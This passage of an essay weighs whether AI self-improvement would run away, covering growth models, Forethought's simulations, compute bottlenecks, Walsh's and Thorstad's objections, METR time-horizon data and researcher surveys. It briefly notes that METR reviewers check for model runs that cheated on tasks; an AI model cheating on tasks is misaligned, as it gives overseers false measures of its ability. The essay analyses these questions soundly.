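The doubters' forecasts were best when they criticised a particular method. Rutherford was right about proton beams, Minsky and Papert about single-layer perceptrons, and the committee of 1966 about the translation programs of its day. Rutherford, Minsky and Papert went wrong when they extended their doubts to methods that nobody had yet made to work. Showing that current language models can't become superintelligent would therefore be a good reason to expect a longer wait, but only a weak reason to think that no machine ever will. Likewise, believers can't use Rutherford's mistake to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Szilard needed a fact about uranium that nobody knew in 1933, and he could not have predicted when somebody would find it.

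## Whether self-improvement would run away

An intelligence explosion depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research as the easy improvements run out. Nobody has measured this balance, just as nobody had measured the equivalent quantity for Szilard's chain reaction in 1933. Good had no doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may not if returns diminish or a scarce input limits progress.

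### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work AI systems can do on a fixed set of computers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to A. A simple model is then

dA/dt = cA^(1+s),

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, c sets the starting pace, and s is the strength of the feedback after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of cA^s. Doubling A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, and the next doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long.

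If s is above zero, each doubling is faster than the last. If s is zero, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If s is below zero, each doubling is slower than the last, though A can keep rising.

Suppose that s = 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling takes about 71% of the time of the one before, so the second takes 0.71 years, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.35. These times add up to a finite total:

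1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + … = 1/(1 − 0.71) ≈ 3.4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years, so A reaches infinity on a definite date. Smaller values of s are much less dramatic, as the time needed for a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) shows:

| s | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.3 years |
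| 0.05 | 97% | 8.6 years |
| 0 | 100% | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 141% | 75 years |

The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which is finite on any given date. A mathematical singularity needs a function like 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1 and is the equation above with s = 1.

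No real process reaches infinity. In the example with s = 0.5, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours and the thirtieth about 23 minutes. Training a large AI model takes far longer, as do many experiments. A fixed set of computers can also perform only so many operations per second, so there must be some best possible program for them. The equation can therefore describe only a limited period, and the practical question is how far A rises before s falls to zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of ending, in which a period of self-amplification stops because research gets harder.

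### Returns to research

Nobody can observe s directly, because AI systems don't yet do all the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, build it from three quantities:

- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Their central value is 0.25.
- λ allows for people getting in each other's way when they work in parallel. It would be 1 if twice as many researchers made progress twice as fast, and they use 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for it.
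- α is the share of progress that comes from thinking, as opposed to running experiments on computers. They use 0.5.

In their model s = λα − β, so the central values give s = 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. They report their results using the ratio r = λα/β, which is 1.2 at those values. When r is above 1, s is above zero. The ratio is convenient because past data can help estimate it. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles.

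The best data they found concern programs that recognise images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training such programs doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted this figure to fit a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | 1.4 |
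| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training as well | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030, before full automation | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Several of these adjustments are guesses. For the first, for example, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, r would have been about 1.0, on the border between acceleration and slowdown.

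They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and put the chance that progress would speed up, at least at first, at about 60%. Even the most favourable values in their ranges give an s of about 0.43, so the example with s = 0.5 is more explosive than anything they consider.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), a central objection by the philosopher David Thorstad is that research gets harder over time. In one of his examples, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. The history of chips therefore gives little support to the idea that each improvement makes the next one easier.

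But ideas can get harder to find without preventing a runaway. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of output. If denser chips had also increased the number of researchers in proportion, progress would have accelerated. They didn't, so the industry had to keep hiring. AI differs from chips because improving it may also increase the supply of researchers. Thorstad's evidence leaves open whether the returns would then be high enough, but it does show that high returns can't be assumed.

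### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden use these estimates to simulate what would happen after an AI company fully automated its research. They define this as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's stock of computers stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to make sure it is safe.

This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast as before, with a range from 2 to 32, because the AI systems would still duplicate each other's work and wait for experiments. They also assume that there is a limit to how far software can improve. To estimate that limit, they compare AI training with how efficiently people learn during a lifetime, then guess how far human learning could improve. They conclude that training could become between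 a million and ten million billion times more efficient, a range so wide that it mostly reflects how little is known about the limit.

They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into a year or less, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years would. They measure a year of progress by the recent pace, including gains from software and additional computers. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't have much confidence in the specific numbers.

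At their central values, most of this compression comes from the initial jump in speed. They assume that overall progress has recently been twice as fast as software alone would provide, so three years of it equal six years of software progress. At eight times the old speed, those six years take nine months, even without further acceleration. The runaway phase is weak and short because r falls steadily to zero in the model as software approaches its ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the distance. Progress would still be very fast then, but it would be slowing down.

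### When thinking cannot replace computing

In Davidson and Houlden's formula, enough additional thinking can make up for any shortage of computers. Skeptics doubt this because machine learning researchers mostly find out what works by trying it. Past some point, a million more AI researchers might not speed up progress, because they would have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Economists describe such cases with a formula that combines two inputs. If K is computing power, L is thinking and the two matter equally, the pace of research is

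Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, then L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, and Y never exceeds 2^(−1/ρ). When ρ is −1, no amount of thinking can more than double the pace. When it is −0.4, which matches one estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times the starting pace. The limit rises to 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1. Davidson and Houlden assume ρ is zero, in which case there is no limit.

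Once research gets close to such a limit, it can speed up only as fast as the supply of computers grows. That could still be fast, since the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Progress limited to that pace could still change the world, but it wouldn't be the sudden software-only explosion that many people imagine.

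Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, but argues that estimates from studies of manufacturing overstate the problem. Those studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In addition, more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same computers, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent.

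A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't let us run more of them. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over the past decade, because the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply, but the number of researchers also rose quickly during that decade.

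Its other main argument is weaker. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible, so it expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. This judgement comes from talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and the researchers may well be wrong. Forethought admits that a skeptic could accept a low limit. It gives a 10–40% chance that an explosion will happen despite bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in under a year without more hardware.

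Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, using what AI companies had bought. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly from people to computers, the two are evidently good substitutes.

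They report the answer as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, additional thinking can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, computing will eventually limit research. In the second case, they show, software self-improvement could run away only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers would also have set off an explosion, which they think is implausible.

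They got opposite results from the same data. When they treated computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, so thinking and computing easily replaced each other. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that more thinking is useless without more experiments.

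The results differ because a unit of computing became cheaper relative to wages, while the rapid growth of the largest models made an experiment near the frontier more expensive. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If a company spends a larger share on an input as its price falls, that suggests the input easily replaces labor. A larger share despite a rising price suggests that the company can't do without it.

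The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The figure itself is also doubtful. It implies that research used a third as much computing as training, but according to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. So the evidence from 2025 doesn't justify confidence that self-improvement would run away or that limited computing would prevent it.

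People could also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and assumes that both kinds are necessary. In this model, improvements in AI get more research out of each computer and also shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. If a project takes people 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, and making the AI more efficient won't shorten it. Progress can speed up further only if AI learns to do some of the remaining tasks.

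### Walsh's objections

Walsh offers six arguments against a runaway, and the one about diminishing returns has held up best. For example, if the first generation of AI gains half the starting intelligence, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, even infinitely many generations will no more than double the starting intelligence. He notes that AI researchers have often made easy gains at first and then run into great difficulty. The estimates of r are meant to measure these returns, but they are too uncertain to prove him right or wrong.

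His "fast thinking dog" argument is that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects superintelligence from faster chips alone. It is weaker against the scenario Davidson and Houlden describe, because the AI systems in it can already do research as well as people can, and a competent researcher who thinks 30 times as fast gets more done.

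Walsh also argues that human intelligence is nothing special and that we have no reason to expect a tipping point there. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* supports him on this. In its model, the change to self-amplifying growth depends on how strongly AI contributes to research and how fast research gets harder, and it need not happen at any particular level of capability. An AI system could be better than people at most things without growth becoming self-amplifying. But a runaway could also begin with systems that are worse than people at many things, as long as they are good at AI research.

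Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Better speech recognition had not led to better learning algorithms, which only people had improved. That was true when he wrote, but AI systems have since begun to work on AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. The distinction is still useful because AI can contribute to research without contributing enough to sustain an acceleration.

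Walsh's last two arguments are about physical limits on intelligence and problems too complex for any computer. Such limits surely exist, so any runaway should eventually end. But they would prevent one from starting only if they were close to the human level, and Walsh grants that there is no reason to think they are.

Thorstad also objects that over several decades computing power rose exponentially while the ratings of chess programs rose only roughly linearly, so more resources seem to bring steadily poorer returns. But chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Walsh makes the point more generally against believers in the singularity, arguing that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can't settle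 whether self-improvement would run away, which depends on how much a given improvement speeds up the research behind the next one.

### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that effect for the AI systems of 2026. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if human labour and computing stayed fixed, or equivalently, whether s in the equation above is greater than zero. Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop.

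1. Companies have been tripling their research effort each year, and the efficiency of their algorithms has also tripled each year. So doubling the effort roughly doubles the efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again. This requires a gain of roughly 15% in research productivity per point.

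Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, differ by one point. Under this theoretical model, Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The best figure Cunningham and colleagues could find was lower, at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points gives the 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high and conclude that present feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

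The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. They chose an estimate that the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, but they also cite one of tenfold growth. Using the tenfold estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, and the staff's estimate would exceed it. But technical workers in a survey thought AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is 4.4% per point, below both thresholds.

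An average over a year and a half can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each additional point on research has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them repeat this in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, but call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They also warn that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution of AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. So someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun may be right by the weak definition without having evidence of a runaway.

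A small experiment suggests that easy improvements can run out quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that each 1% gain took very roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models have made only small contributions so far. One contest with a small model is weak evidence about the leading laboratories, but it is a more direct measurement than asking staff how productive they feel.

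Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose that two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before. They call such an episode a growth spurt. It seems likely where results are easy to check, as when a programmer makes existing code run faster. Some discoveries also help only in larger models, so a laboratory with a fixed number of computers might be unable to use many of the ideas its AI systems produced.

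Money could relieve some of these shortages. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This larger loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if the software loop could not. It would be slower, because chip factories and power stations take time to build, and people would have plenty of time to object. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

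### Signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence of an approaching singularity in national statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) sets out what the data should show if computers were about to make economic growth run away. Computers and other capital would have to replace human labour easily. A rising share of income would then go to the owners of capital, the stock of capital would grow faster than output, and productivity would grow faster and faster. Consumers would also have to spend more of their money on the goods that computers make cheaply. If they spent it on services like haircuts and nursing care instead, slow productivity growth in those industries would hold back the whole economy.

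Most of his tests were negative. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data came from before the recent boom in AI, but a newer survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite is consistent with his conclusion. Nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

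These tests are better at confirming a runaway than at giving early warning of one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the software loop to accelerate. A laboratory's models could improve extraordinarily fast for a year while hospitals, shops and building sites carried on much as before, and Nordhaus's indicators would barely move. The tests are still strong evidence against the claim that the economy is already close to a singularity.

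### Superhuman AI without a runaway

Walsh predicted that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, although he considered a runaway improbable. He thought people might have to painfully program much of it themselves. The two beliefs are compatible because machines could pass the human level without the accelerating progress that a runaway requires. Laboratories could reach that level by training larger models on more chips each year, with researchers doing most of the thinking.

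AI could greatly speed up its own development without a runaway. Suppose full automation makes software research eight times as fast, as in Forethought's central estimate, but r is 0.8 instead of 1.2. Then s is about −0.075 and each doubling takes 5% longer than the last. If software was doubling every three months before automation, the first doubling afterwards takes about 11 days. Despite the slowdown, six years' worth of progress at the old pace takes about 17 months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise finds that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying.

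People living through those 17 months might well call them an intelligence explosion, and governments would have little time to respond. But whether a runaway is inevitable depends on s, and the best available estimates of s are so close to zero that nobody can be sure whether it is positive or negative.

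## What measurements and expert forecasts show

Many people who expect a singularity rely on a simpler argument than any feedback model. They say technology has been speeding up for centuries, so it will keep speeding up until machines overtake us.

### Extending a curve

This argument is older than the computer. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. Fisher and Severini recount that he later applied the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

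Coal output had been doubling about every ten years. If that had continued, output would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew about tenfold. Oil and gas took over some of the growth, yet total world energy use also fell far short of doubling every decade.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns allows for disappointments like coal. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially for a while and then levelling off. But he thinks new technologies build on old ones and take over from them, so history is "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which add up to steady exponential growth. He started from the microchip and puts the Singularity, which he describes as a fusion of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s.

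The cascade continues only if a successor always arrives in time, and past successors don't guarantee another. Energy fits the law poorly, because growth slowed even though successors to coal arrived.

An exponential curve is also hard to distinguish from the early part of an S-curve. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts out almost identically but will level off at 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, after ten at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. Nobody could tell them apart from only the first five years of imperfect data. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of test results, since tiny differences in the early measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Its other reason is that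 it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

Even a trend curve that fits perfectly is based only on a history in which companies kept buying more chips and hiring more researchers. It can help estimate how long superintelligence would take if they continue, but not what would happen if they stopped, and some laboratories did pause training for a time in 2026. A trend can therefore support a forecast, but it can't show that superintelligence is strictly inevitable.

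### METR's time horizons

The best-known curve in AI today comes from METR. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR works it out as follows:

1. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
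2. An AI model attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the fraction is 1/2. Setting p to 0.8 instead gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/b) and much shorter.

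The 50% and 80% horizons can grow at quite different speeds. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists METR's values as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes. The headline 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon, the length of task the model could do fairly reliably, rose by about two fifths.

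A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works unattended. AI usually finishes much faster. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most real work depends on other people and on knowledge of what came before, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can do any 12-hour job half the time. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who knows the project. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

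The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If a model reached 16 hours in May 2026, models would need log₂(500/16) ≈ 5 more doublings to manage a three-month research project, or about 500 hours of work.

| Data used | Doubling time | 500-hour tasks, half the time |
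|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | January 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | July 2027 |

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a paper with a similar estimate, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Such extrapolations are tentative because they go far beyond the tasks on which anyone had tested the models.

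METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks on that page. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. The uncertainty was large even before models reached that point. METR (2026) first gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same note, METR warns that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. *Time Horizon 1.1* also revised earlier estimates by using new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a statistical mistake cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

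*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 scored between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a laboratory could raise its score by training on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the trend doesn't depend on those few tasks, since it goes back six years and other data sets show similar exponential growth. That is a good defence of the overall trend, but any single model's score could still be unreliable.

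A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the measure itself. But his finding doesn't explain why the horizon kept doubling quickly after they had passed that range.

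Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

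### Whether progress is accelerating

An exponential trend is compatible with ordinary, steady investment. A runaway would show up as a rising growth rate, which would bend the trend upward from an exponential.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows one such bend. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then the rise has been fairly steady. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. As with chess ratings, though, a steady rise in points could accompany an accelerating effect on research.

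METR found more acceleration inside Anthropic, which it examined from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to training and computing data, staff interviews, and the results of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On an index of test results that Anthropic uses, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

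METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with much uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It added that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

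Other figures from Anthropic vary with what they measure. In September 2026 the company reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Staff told METR that AI advanced the work mainly as an assistant and less through contributions it made on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

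In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares METR's result with Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that come with its models. About six weeks before METR's result, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it later estimated about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models, so the three figures don't necessarily show an acceleration in progress. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

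They do make it less likely. But a comparison of two periods yields only one ratio, and a one-time gain from good AI assistants could produce the same ratio as the start of a runaway. Better evidence of a runaway would be several successive periods, each faster than the last, with the number of researchers and the supply of computing held fixed or at least allowed for. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR found no clear bottleneck. METR did say it had seen no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it also said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

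### Which doubts have held up

Some doubters had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, Greenblatt's forecast was too low.

Panels of forecasters have also lagged behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting events. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR added Claude Mythos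 Preview to the chart at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The same experts thought that 8 hours at 80% success would most likely come by 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings. If the 80% horizon doubled every 196 days, the slowest of METR's fitted rates for the 50% horizon, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027, so the panel's dates require a sharp slowdown.

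Doubts about AI's ability to do messier work have held up better. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that laboratories train models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but badly for tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Kapoor, the sceptic who regards AI as a normal technology, was not surprised that the models fell short.

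In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy technologist and writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He relies on figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He writes that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict. He thinks tests have a built-in bias because people can automatically score only tasks with a clear right answer.

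Naam is right that real work is the better thing to measure, but four months is a short time. People also tend to give an assistant harder jobs as it improves, which would make its success rate look flat even as its ability grew. And he uses little if any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence and METR's don't necessarily conflict. Assistants that fail at long, messy projects could still speed up a laboratory a good deal if researchers give them the many short, checkable tasks within those projects.

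*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI improves in sudden leaps on narrow groups of tasks or gradually on most tasks at once. Experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 written tasks from American occupations, and the results showed steady improvement across most tasks, with little sign of leaps. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

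This progress is fast by historical standards, which makes it hard to defend the claim that AI has stalled. It also looks nothing like runaway progress, though that would show up late in office tasks, as it would in Nordhaus's economic indicators.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. Its fourth survey took place in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

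The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers estimated when the chance of this would reach 50%:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Earlier forecasters tended to put human-level AI about twenty years away, no matter when they made the forecast. These researchers instead moved their predicted date 19 years earlier over an eight-year period, apparently in response to what they saw. They could still be wrong, and their latest answers were already more than 18 months old when published.

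AI Impacts thinks that its sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. This matters because company researchers and academics disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. All of them accepted that recursive improvement was possible, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but optimists are also more likely to join such companies.

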